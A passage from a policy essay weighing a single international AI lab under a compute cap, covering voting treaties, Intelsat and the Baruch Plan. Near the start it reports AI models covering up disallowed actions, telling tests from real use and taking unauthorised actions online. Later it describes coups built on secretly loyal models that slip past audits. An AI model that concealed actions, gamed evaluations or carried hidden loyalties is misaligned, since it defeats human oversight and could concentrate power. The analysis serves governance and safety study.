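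That finding matters for MAGIC's stopping rule because staff eager to resume could, in good faith, train a model on their own safety tests and get high scores that were little evidence of safety. Kutasov and colleagues could check for this because they had kept some tests separate from the training. They also concede that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own, and that aligning superintelligent models remains unsolved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had already warned that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use.

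Some problems appear only as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers with only GPT-4-level models could hardly have studied this change. Lindsey also noted that Claude and other AI systems had tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that investigating such behaviour often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. His team at Anthropic has moved towards inspecting models' internal activity directly, partly because their written reasoning may reveal less in future.

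This is the best recent evidence that safety research needs advanced models, but it does not yet show a need for models more advanced than today's. Companies have already trained Mythos 5.2 and Astra, and a government could require them to let approved researchers examine the models' internals. The case for exempting one lab would become stronger once scientists had learned what they could from existing models, but they are a long way from that. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger judged most current language models fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. The incidents of 2026 suggest that even his judgement of current models was too favourable.

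### Independent approaches and outside critics

Having more laboratories raises both the chance of disaster and the chance of finding a solution. If five independent teams each had a 10% chance of solving a safety problem within a decade, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 41%, compared with 10% for a single team. A single lab could fund several teams, and outsiders could keep working below the cap, so moving to one lab would reduce the chance of a solution by less than these figures suggest. But teams under one management tend to share assumptions about which ideas are worth pursuing.

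In interpretability research, for example, a single lab run by people who shared the larger companies' priorities might never have funded work that a smaller company pursued. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models to more practical problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Meanwhile Nick Cammarata, at the smaller company Goodfire, became more hopeful about the ambitious approach. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises his argument: about 90% of the artificial neurons Cammarata audited in one open model seemed to have a single main job, so whole networks may be easier to understand than researchers had assumed. This is still a working hypothesis and may be wrong.

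Outsiders also find faults that insiders miss or have reasons to play down. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, and Anthropic has planned an independent review by METR. Kutasov and colleagues want other laboratories to repeat their experiments, because the results may depend on details of Anthropic's training that they have not documented. If MAGIC were the only lab with models of a given size, nobody else could repeat its experiments at that scale.

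A single lab could become careless without competitors or critics, which could cancel the safety benefit of having only one. If five labs each have a 5% risk, and four-fifths of that risk comes from a flaw they all share, their combined risk is about 9%. A single lab whose own risk rose to 10% would be more dangerous than all five together. If the five labs' risks were fully independent, their combined risk would be about 23%, and the single lab would be more dangerous only if its risk rose above that.

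This makes the small network of labs that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested as a fallback look better. Armstrong and colleagues found that lower enmity always reduces the danger, and they recommended lowering it through joint projects and shared discoveries. When teams do not know one another's capabilities and μ = 1, even ten teams choose total safety as long as enmity, e, is no higher than 0.1. Labs with a common budget and no prize for finishing first might come close to that level of enmity.

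Several labs would not necessarily think independently if one director chose all their leaders and could close any lab that caused trouble. Critics inside the labs would need budgets and appointments that the director did not control, as well as permission to report their findings to the member states.

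## Who would control the lab and its products

Even if the lab never lost control of its models, the people directing it would control systems that nobody else could lawfully match under the moratorium. The danger from this concentration of power would grow with the lab's success, because its directors would become powerful only once it had built a system far more capable than any model under the cap.

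Hausenloy and colleagues addressed control mainly by promising that members would share the benefits equitably, but they did not define "equitably". Equal shares per country would give India as much as New Zealand, while equal shares per person would give it more than 250 times as much. The choice would matter for profits and for access to general-purpose systems that need scarce chips to run, but hardly for scientific discoveries, which every member can use at the same time.

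Recruiters would fill the few places in the most sensitive research by weighing candidates' expertise, conflicts of interest and security checks, and would seek a mix of nationalities where possible. Hausenloy and colleagues expected states without access to that research to join anyway, for the economic benefits and greater safety. Most member states would have to rely on a small group of cleared scientists to tell them what the lab had built.

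The MAGIC paper has no voting rules and leaves open who would appoint the lab's leaders, how members could remove them, and who would command the lab's systems after member states deployed them. Those gaps matter because the lab would have a monopoly on very advanced AI. The people running the lab could seize power, its host or strongest member could take it over, a majority of members could impose their values permanently, or whoever was in charge could withhold the benefits.

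### How sole possession could lead to abuse

A coup usually needs many soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI able to replace those people would remove this check. The report concerns systems that surpass top human experts at tasks such as cyberattacks, weapons design and strategic planning.

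The director of a sole lab might begin a plot to seize power by replacing researchers with AI systems that obeyed only the director, then ordering those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal too. Each generation could pass the loyalty on, eventually to systems that governments bought for their armies. A director with private access to the best models could also use them to hack military systems that others had built.

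Competition makes such plots harder, because rival developers can examine one another's systems and supply the AI that monitors them. With only one lab, outside auditors would know far less than its staff about how to hide a loyalty in a model. The most capable auditing tools would be the lab's own models, which might have the same hidden loyalty. Forethought was considering a single project in one country. MAGIC would remove foreign rivals as well, although a director would have to deceive all of its staff, who would come from many states.

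To make insider plots harder, Forethought recommends that different teams control different stages of development, that several people review all the code, and that independent auditors examine the training data and the model's internals. Staff would also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several places, so that any later change could be detected. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty inserted during training. MAGIC's separate compartments would divide the work as Forethought suggests, but would also leave few people who knew enough to recognise a plot.

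A host government could seize the lab openly. It controls the police and the electricity supply around the site, and it could send in troops after the lab had built something worth taking. A small neutral host such as Singapore might be less tempted to do this, but it could not stop a great power from seizing the lab. A powerful member state could also gain control without force, by supplying most of the money, chips and staff and threatening to withdraw them.

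Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that if AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project that owned it might be able to disarm every army and prevent anyone from building a rival. It would then be a world government in practice. The paper calls these abilities speculative, and they depend on progress being fast, sustained and confined to one project.

The lab could also decide too much for the rest of the world while obeying all its own rules. By default, its governing board would choose which values the models follow and whose instructions they accept. States with most of the votes could write their own views on religion or free speech into the models, which would then help design later models. The losers in an ordinary democracy can hope to win the next election, but here they might have no leverage left, because a government that can replace its workers and soldiers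 with AI depends much less on people's consent.

The lab's managers could withhold benefits without conspiring to. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competition pushes firms to sell better products to more people for less money, and a sole project would lack that incentive. Its managers could cite safety for each delay, often sincerely, and outsiders would struggle to contradict them.

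Forethought suggests limiting a single project to basic training and safety testing. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. But a powerful project could ignore or repeal such a rule more easily than it could escape real competitors. Largely for this reason, Forethought tentatively concluded that merging Western AGI projects into one would probably do more harm than good, though it stressed that the answer was very unclear.

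### Intelsat as a model

Some designers of a shared project have looked for a precedent in which a dominant country accepted limits on its power. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes Intelsat, the consortium that built and owned the first global communications satellite system, as a model. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to create it. Members invested in the system, paid to use it and received a return on their capital. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

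Members' votes depended on their expected use of the satellites. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and had a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, so it could block any decision and pass ordinary ones alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European votes. For certain decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

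The interim agreements also committed the parties to negotiate again. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. As competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables grew, Intelsat lost its members' support, and they privatised it in 2001.

The renegotiation would be the hardest part to copy. American officials expected their technical lead to shrink, so they gave up later influence in exchange for early control. A country with AGI and a growing lead would have less reason to give anything up. Control of AGI might also give someone the means to overthrow a government, which control of telephone satellites never did.

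### MacAskill's draft treaty

The philosopher William MacAskill adapted Intelsat's rules in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a treaty in plain English. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. Other countries and companies worth more than $1 trillion could buy in later.

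China could join in this way, but MacAskill assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. He concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries a say.

MacAskill's project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. It would eventually build superintelligence. MAGIC would deliberately go slowly from the start, whereas MacAskill would accept earlier AGI in return for a lead large enough for the project to pause at dangerous moments.

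The treaty's restriction on outside training is also looser than MAGIC's. In MacAskill's summary, members would ban all frontier training outside the project. Under the treaty text, however, a member could train a model above 10^27 FLOP if the project approved and could verify that the model would not gain the ability to automate much AI research. That threshold is a thousand times MAGIC's and about twice the compute used for Grok-3, and the project could change it. The rule works more like a licence than a monopoly, although the project granting permission would be the applicants' largest competitor.

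Ownership would determine each holder's share of profits and votes. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Later members could buy 23% in stages, but shares held by companies would carry no votes. The remaining 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not trained above the limit without permission or attacked a member. Half of that 10% would be split equally among these countries and half in proportion to their populations.

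If 180 countries shared the 10%, a country with 1% of the world's people would get about 0.08% of the project. The United States, with 4.2% of the world's people, would own about 160 times as much per person, although it would have to pay for its shares and the other country apparently would not. Countries in good standing could also buy access to the models the project chose to offer, and the project would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with non-members.

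The United States would have more than half the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need broader support. These include choosing the company that builds AGI, deploying a model, releasing its weights (its internal numbers), amending or enforcing the treaty, and setting limits on the models' values. MacAskill says these limits should prevent the models from being loyal to any one country or person.

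The treaty does not define deployment. If the term does not cover using a model inside the project, the United States could authorise internal use by itself, and internal use might be enough for insiders to carry out a coup.

### Who could force or block a release

MacAskill's summary and treaty text have different rules for major decisions. The summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), while the treaty text requires only two-thirds of the votes. It is also unclear how much equity would carry votes, because companies might buy the shares set aside for later members, and the treaty does not specify whether non-members could vote with their 10%.

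Suppose the project's contractor asks to release a model's weights, and the eight smaller founders each own a 1.875% stake. The table gives the vote for release under two rules. Under the first, countries hold all the equity and can vote with it. Under the second, only the founders can vote. Both rules require at least 66.7% for release.

| In favour of release | Founders in favour | Vote if all equity counts | Vote if only founders vote |
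|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 1 | 52% | 77.6% |
| United States and four other founders | 5 | 59.5% | 88.8% |
| United States and five other founders | 6 | 61.4% | 91.6% |
| All nine founders | 9 | 67% | 100% |
| United States and every country that is not a founder | 1 | 85% | 77.6% |
| Everyone except the United States | 8 | 48% | 22.4% |

If all the equity counts, the United States cannot release the weights alone because it is 14.7 percentage points short of a two-thirds majority. Under the treaty text, it could get those points from countries that are not founders, without the support of any other founder. If only founders vote, it could release the weights against the wishes of every other country. It would have a two-thirds majority by itself unless other countries could vote with more than 26% of the equity.

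The summary's rule is much safer for the allies. The United States would always need five other founders to agree to a release, so any four of the others could block it, even with only 7.5% of the equity between them. MacAskill's treaty would have to include that rule to protect the allies.

Under either rule, no coalition could force a release over the United States' objection. The United States could also use its veto to keep a useful medical model from everyone else, since deployment is a major decision too. A treaty could set a lower voting threshold for products that independent examiners had found safe, and require a large majority only for releasing weights, which nobody can recall. The veto would also cover enforcement, so the United States could block any penalty for its own violations.

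MacAskill therefore adds physical checks. Half of the project's chips would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key, so that six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, suggests Shamir's secret sharing for this. The method makes the key the constant term of a polynomial of degree five and gives each founder one point on the curve. Any six points reveal the key, but five are consistent with every possible key. The United States could then win a vote and still be unable to unlock a stored model. A running model would be harder to protect, because the chips need usable weights while they run it, and half of the chips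 would be in the United States.

MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept other countries holding kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. If the United States owned half the chips, it would still have half the computing power after the other founders destroyed theirs, along with any model it had already copied.

The treaty calls these arrangements interim, and members would have to agree on final ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought supports a delay because people could design better institutions later, with AI's help. It also recommends fixed voting shares, since a country could otherwise gain votes by creating digital citizens. The treaty does not specify what happens if the talks fail, and if the interim votes continued, the American majority would become permanent.

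### The coalition and its alternatives

MacAskill compared his project with three alternatives. A project run only by the United States could decide faster and might keep secrets more easily, but it would put fewer limits on one government and be less likely to share its benefits. Regulated private companies would spread power and innovate more, but they would probably race harder and have weaker security. A United Nations project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but it would be harder to establish, concede more to authoritarian governments, and risk deadlock in the Security Council.

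Another argument for a coalition of democracies is that moving from one dictator to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, whereas going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only about tenfold. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with only 31% in the countries most likely to join such a coalition.

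These figures are stronger evidence for preferring a coalition to a dictator than for excluding most of humanity. Counting people does not measure how much their outlooks differ, and nine rich allies could share values that billions of others reject.

MacAskill tentatively preferred the coalition to all three alternatives. He has since become more hesitant, partly because he now thinks commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. He also now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have only a modest effect, which would give any one project a smaller lead.

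### Several labs, or several off switches

Voting rules restrain a lab only while its leaders obey them. A network of labs would add another check, because if one lab broke the rules, some of the others would have equally powerful AI. Citing Yoshua Bengio, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested fewer than ten coordinated labs as a fallback.

Bengio argued in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that non-profit labs in several democracies should work together to build safe AI that could defend humanity against rogue AI. Governments would provide most of the money but would not control the labs. The labs' rules would forbid them to seek military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set standards and might pool computing power. The labs would share discoveries with one another, keep dangerous ones from everyone else, and pass safe and useful ones, such as medical advances, to universities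 and companies.

If one country's democracy collapsed or its lab created a rogue AI, the other countries could respond with comparable systems. A plotter would have to take over labs in several countries. But this balance would last only while the labs shared their progress, and a lab that made a breakthrough could hide it. Sharing could also spread a secret loyalty if all the labs built on the same model. The umbrella organisation could itself become a single authority if it controlled all the labs' chips and money.

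The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal that builds partly on MAGIC, would keep most frontier chips under one international organisation but let member states shut them down. The organisation would develop models at a few secure sites and monitor how members used them. It could cut off a member that misused AI.

The members would have two ways to stop the organisation or a dangerous project elsewhere. A minority of perhaps 30%, such as any six of 20 members, could trigger remote off switches on the chips, so even a large majority could not protect leaders who abused their power. As a last resort, a single state with the necessary weapons could attack the sites, which the organisation would build far from cities to limit casualties.

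The proposal also includes a way to remove leaders, which MAGIC does not cover. It is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, created in the 1950s, which had a strong executive. Leaders would serve fixed terms under the scrutiny of member governments, and a parliament could dismiss them. Members could also vote to pause development against the leaders' wishes. Members would later regain control of more chips, under quotas that took account of population and need, and would share the technologies developed by AI.

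It makes sense to require fewer votes to stop a dangerous system than to release one. Still, an off switch cannot make anyone share benefits, and six governments could threaten a shutdown to win unrelated concessions. Members would also hesitate to shut down the organisation's AI once their hospitals and factories relied on it. The threat of attack would mostly protect countries with powerful armed forces, and an attack on a site inside a nuclear-armed state could start a war. Neither a shutdown nor an attack would stop insiders who had already copied the model to other chips.

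### Private firms with owners around the world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to one or more private companies and encouraging people and governments everywhere to buy shares. The host country would regulate safety and could halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose punitive taxes on them. Some data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke its promise.

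Bostrom hopes that established property law will prove more robust than an institution invented for AGI. Powerful investors in many countries would have a personal reason to oppose confiscation, which would make capture by the host harder. His plan has no worldwide cap on training, and the version with several companies resembles today's industry. In the version with one company, the host would help that company get ahead, for example by restricting its rivals' access to chips, so the monopoly risks would return.

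Wealth would determine who benefited most. Bostrom compares plans using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone owns an equal share to 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates that world share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. A nationalised American project would have one of about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because the other 95.8% of humanity would have none.

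That argument is weaker against an international project. With each government's stake in MacAskill's project divided equally among its citizens, the score would be roughly 0.6 if the shares for sale were spread evenly across the rest of the world, and 0.85 if a few rich investors bought them all. Bostrom accepts that more inclusive plans are conceivable, but doubts that those who now hold power would agree to them.

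Votes could be far more concentrated than profits. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 90% of shares were in the lowest class, 9% in the middle and 1% in the highest, the owners of that 1% would cast 85% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes, like profits, to be widely distributed, but suggests giving the most powerful shares to founders and other key parties. That would leave the risk of insiders seizing control much as it is in a private company today.

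### Whether competition would also end in one winner

Supporters of a joint lab can reply that rejecting it might not prevent a monopoly. Training costs are rising, so fewer companies can afford to compete. The first company to automate AI research might get far ahead of the others, then use its lead to buy more chips, lobby for rules against its rivals or sabotage them. Forethought expects that a government would eventually take over a private project that reached AGI first, probably in haste and without allies. Whoever controlled that project would have the same power as a joint lab, but no foreign members could vote against it.

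Forethought does not consider that outcome inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both survive. Governments can use competition law against a monopolist and can require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.

They could also require the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of arithmetic used in training and improvements in algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency improves threefold to tenfold a year, rivals with those weights would be about seven to ten months behind. That lead could still be dangerous if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

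The reply is therefore strong against unregulated competition but weaker against competition that governments supervise closely. A government can also overrule a company because it has courts, police and an army. Only the members of a worldwide lab, acting together, could overrule it, and only if they had kept enough chips and expertise of their own.

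## How states would be brought to join and comply

*Taking control* proposes that the United States or Britain begin the moratorium with a national cap, then draft a treaty to extend the cap to other countries and establish MAGIC. Miotti and Wasil thought national rules that already worked would give other governments something to build on.

### The missed timetable

The treaty was to go before a second summit in May 2024, six months after Bletchley. Most of the major AI powers were to sign it by November 2024 and then meet at least once a year to review the cap. Elsewhere in the paper, Miotti and Wasil suggested a faster start, in which Britain would call a summit within three months to found MAGIC.

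Delegates at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, had no such treaty to consider. Sixteen AI companies made voluntary safety commitments there, the kind of self-regulation that *Taking control* had dismissed as inadequate. At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The major powers have still not signed a treaty that caps training.

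None of them has adopted a national cap either. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP but did not forbid them, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. GCSP's opinion article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes newer rules in South Korea and China under which models near 10^26 FLOP receive closer scrutiny. Those thresholds are about a hundred times MAGIC's cap, and developers are allowed to cross them. In a June 2026 order, Trump rejected mandatory licensing and told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release.

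Miotti and Wasil believed the public supported them. They cited polls in which 82% of Americans preferred to slow AI development and 78% of British respondents supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI. The British figure is not evidence of support for a joint laboratory, because a watchdog is an inspection body.

The first country to cap training would also take a large risk. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, foreign companies' largest runs would more than double in the six months before the treaty summit. Britain could take that risk more easily than the United States, but most leading developers are American, so a British cap would restrain few of them. A president could impose an American cap by executive order, but the next president could cancel it. A formal treaty would last longer but would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

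Governments could protect the first country to sign by agreeing that no cap takes effect until the others have ratified the treaty, but any one of those others could then block it by not ratifying. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has such a rule, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Several of them have not ratified it, and after 30 years the treaty is still not in force.

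### What each state would give up

States would approach the treaty from very different positions.

| State | What it gives up | What it gains | What it could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state, such as the United States | Its companies' lead and any military advantage from it | Protection against a rival's dangerous project, and a large say in the lab | Keep racing, with a good chance of winning |
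| Close rival, such as China | Its chance of overtaking the leader | A halt to the leader's progress, and access to the lab's results | Race from behind and build its own chips |
| State without frontier AI | Little now, but the option of building such AI later | A share of the benefits, and some protection from other states' accidents | Buy or download models, with almost no influence over the risk |

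A simple calculation shows when all three could accept the same bargain. Suppose that a race has a chance d of ending in disaster for everyone, and that a treaty would reduce this chance to t. Count sole victory as worth 1, and both defeat and disaster as worth 0. A state with a chance p of winning a race that avoids disaster should join if its share of the treaty's benefits, b, meets this condition:

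b > p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − t)

If d is 20% and t is 5%, a leader with a 70% chance of winning would need 59% of the benefits, a rival with a 25% chance would need 21%, and all other states together, with a 5% chance, would need 4%. These shares add up to 84%, so the treaty could make everyone better off.

Overconfidence could prevent a bargain. If the rival put its own chance at 50% while the leader still claimed 70%, the shares they demanded would add up to 105%. But if everyone feared disaster more and put d at 50%, the same two states would be satisfied with 66% between them. The calculation also assumes that states expect one another to comply, and a share is worth less to a government that expects its rivals to cheat.

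Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that a state that doesn't know whether it would win a race has good reason to limit it, but a state confident of winning would prefer less regulation, or rules that keep newcomers out. They conclude that limits would be easiest to agree on before any country pulls far ahead. If the United States or China had a large lead, the other might not be able to offer enough to persuade it to give up that lead.

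The choice between a freeze and a rollback would worsen this conflict. China would have reason to object to a freeze that let companies keep their existing models, since that would preserve the American lead, while the United States would object to a rollback because it would erase much of that lead.

States without frontier AI have the least to lose, but their participation would still matter because a company could escape the cap by moving to any country with enough electricity and chips. Poorer states might doubt that a lab run by richer ones would share its products, and Emery‑Xu and colleagues expect them to hesitate.

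### Rewards for joining and penalties for staying out

Miotti and Wasil propose giving members access to MAGIC's technical expertise. Members would also share the lab's economic benefits, and the founders could offer them votes. Governments would deny advanced hardware to states that stayed out and use sanctions and ordinary diplomacy to bring them in.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is a similar bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections, and in return they receive help with civilian nuclear energy. Many also had a powerful ally that promised to defend them. MAGIC's side of the bargain would be harder to deliver. Reactor technology already existed when governments signed the NPT, but MAGIC might produce nothing new for years, and its secrecy rules would limit the expertise it could share.

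Denying chips works best against countries that cannot make their own. The United States already restricts chip sales to China without a treaty. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department tightened these controls again in November 2026, including those on data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and only under licence. A treaty could therefore add little to the restrictions China already faces. The United States could instead offer to relax its controls as a reward, but China would keep any chips it had bought if it later left the treaty.

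US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. As that industry improves, denying China chips will become a weaker penalty, and China will be better able to train above the cap without foreign help.

The United States would be harder to restrain with penalties. American companies design the leading AI chips, but Taiwan manufactures most of them with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle cut off the United States if it broke the treaty, but both depend on American military support, so the threat would not be very credible.

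### The Baruch Plan

Governments have negotiated over an international monopoly on a dangerous technology before. In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the United Nations had just created a commission to consider how to control atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee to prepare the American position. Its consultants designed most of the plan. David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, led them, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential member of the group.

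The consultants first considered letting each nation run its own atomic plants under international inspection. They unanimously rejected this because they saw "no prospect of security" in relying on inspectors, according to Emery‑Xu and colleagues. A reactor built for peaceful purposes also produces plutonium, which can go into a bomb. Inspectors would have to keep judging what each government intended, and national rivalry would give every government a reason to deceive them.

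The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium mines and run the plants that made material usable in bombs. No nation could lawfully operate such a plant, so inspectors who found one would not have to establish what it was for. Nations could still do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine.

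The authority would also be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. The consultants thought its staff could not recognise a forbidden project unless they knew at least as much as the people who might attempt one. MAGIC would have a very similar exemption, but it would do research to develop the technology safely rather than to help detect cheating.

The report also addressed the danger that a government might seize the plants on its territory. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state could capture most of them, whereas MAGIC would have a single site. A seizure would also be an unmistakable warning. The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages, and the report left open when the country would stop making bombs.

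President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations commission, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the proposed authority but added swift punishment for violators. The five permanent members of the Security Council can normally veto its decisions, but under his version none could use its veto to protect a state that broke the atomic agreement. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the whole system, including the punishments, was working.

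Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the ban taking effect, then settle how to control atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto, which was its main protection in an organisation where the United States had many more allies. It also objected to a foreign-dominated authority owning and inspecting industry on Soviet soil. While the talks continued in July, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll.

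At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council could not adopt it over Soviet opposition. The talks had stalled by the time the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

People still disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. Some blame Baruch for adding automatic punishment, which would have let a majority led by the United States authorise action, perhaps even war, against the Soviet Union. Acheson and Lilienthal both thought this addition was a mistake. Others blame the order of the steps, since the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the Americans still had bombs. Truman felt little urgency to compromise. Emery‑Xu and colleagues note that he insisted the Soviets would "never" build a bomb, although Oppenheimer told him they soon would.

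A third explanation is that Stalin would have rejected any version of the plan. He had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained much of the American design. This explanation is the most persuasive of the three, because the Soviet objections to foreign ownership and inspection applied to both the original report and Baruch's version. But the United States never formally offered the original, so nobody can be sure.

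A founder of MAGIC would face the same problem of which step comes first. The leading state would want inspectors in place before it gave up its lead, but its rival would want that lead gone before admitting them. A compute cap helps here because every state can stop large training runs on the same day. Existing models are more like the American bombs of 1946, because the side with better ones would have to decide whether to give them up.

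### Non-proliferation, verified limits or monopoly

Emery‑Xu and colleagues revisit the 1946 idea under the name "International Monopoly" and compare it with two other ways of controlling military AI.

The first is a non-proliferation regime called NPT+, in which a few powers would keep the technology, stop it from spreading, agree on norms for its use, and compensate the countries they excluded. This would be the easiest to establish because it would leave the great powers' advantages intact. It would also give states less reason to cheat. The tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first did.

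NPT+ does little to restrain the powers inside the club. The pressure to race for nuclear weapons eventually eased because, once each superpower could retaliate after a surprise attack, one more warhead added little. The advantage from more powerful AI might not level off in this way. If each more powerful system continued to bring both a military advantage and a new danger, club members would still have reason to neglect safety.

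The second option is verified limits, such as a compute cap, that would bind the major powers too. The study, whose appendix lists arms control treaties going back to 1868, finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is not a clear exception, because the major powers already had nuclear weapons, which were more useful to them. The convention also had no system of verification, and the Soviet Union violated it. The United States accepted limits on missile defence in 1972 and withdrew once the technology began to look workable.

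The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fits this claim less well. Five major powers agreed to limit battleships, then the most prized weapons at sea. But the treaty left them free to build any number of submarines and smaller warships, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The word "substitute" also makes the claim hard to disprove, since almost every weapon has some alternative. Few technologies have mattered as much as advanced AI might, so the historical record is only moderate evidence that a cap would fail.

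A monopoly, the third option, could need less intrusive monitoring. Inspectors would only have to check that nobody else had a large concentration of advanced chips, not work out what each training run was for. If major powers pooled their resources, the joint project might also get so far ahead that others would see no point in competing. The study suggests that several governments could hold the digital keys needed to start a training run. They could also build the lab where any major power could destroy it with conventional weapons.

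The states in a monopoly could still cheat, and one of them might capture the institution and exclude the others. Emery‑Xu and colleagues consider NPT+ the most feasible of the multilateral options today, but say it is "too soon to tell" which will prove best for AI. They want governments to consider a monopoly again, but do not endorse one.

MAGIC would also miss much of the advantage in monitoring because companies could keep their chips, run existing models and train new ones below the cap. Inspectors would still have to distinguish an illegal run from many legal ones, as they would under a cap without a lab. To avoid this, the lab would have to control nearly all advanced chips, as the 1946 authority would have controlled uranium. But far more businesses now depend on services that run on AI chips than needed uranium in 1946.

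### Problems that the lab adds

A cap requires companies to stop large training runs, but a joint lab would also need some of them to contribute staff, software and trade secrets. The MAGIC documents do not explain whether governments would buy the companies, requisition their work or recruit volunteers. If governments bought the companies, the owners would expect a price that reflected the profits they hoped to make from AGI. If governments relied on volunteers, the companies would keep much of their expertise and could quickly resume large training runs if the treaty collapsed.

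Private ownership currently gives governments some leverage, because a court can fine a company much more easily than it can punish a state. Emery‑Xu and colleagues warn that negotiating a treaty could weaken this advantage, because governments might realise how far behind the companies they were and try to catch up. A joint lab would help them catch up faster by training scientists from each member state in the most advanced methods.

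Those scientists would eventually go home and could take the lab's secrets with them, as happened with a similar European project. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty to develop uranium-enrichment centrifuges together through a company called Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the project from 1972, took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan in 1975, and they helped it build nuclear weapons. Khan came from outside the consortium, whereas MAGIC would deliberately recruit from rival member states.

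Spies would find more in MAGIC than in any single company, because the joint lab would combine the best methods of several. Its background checks would depend partly on information from the scientists' own governments. A government could vouch for a spy it wanted to place there, and the other members might have no independent way to check.

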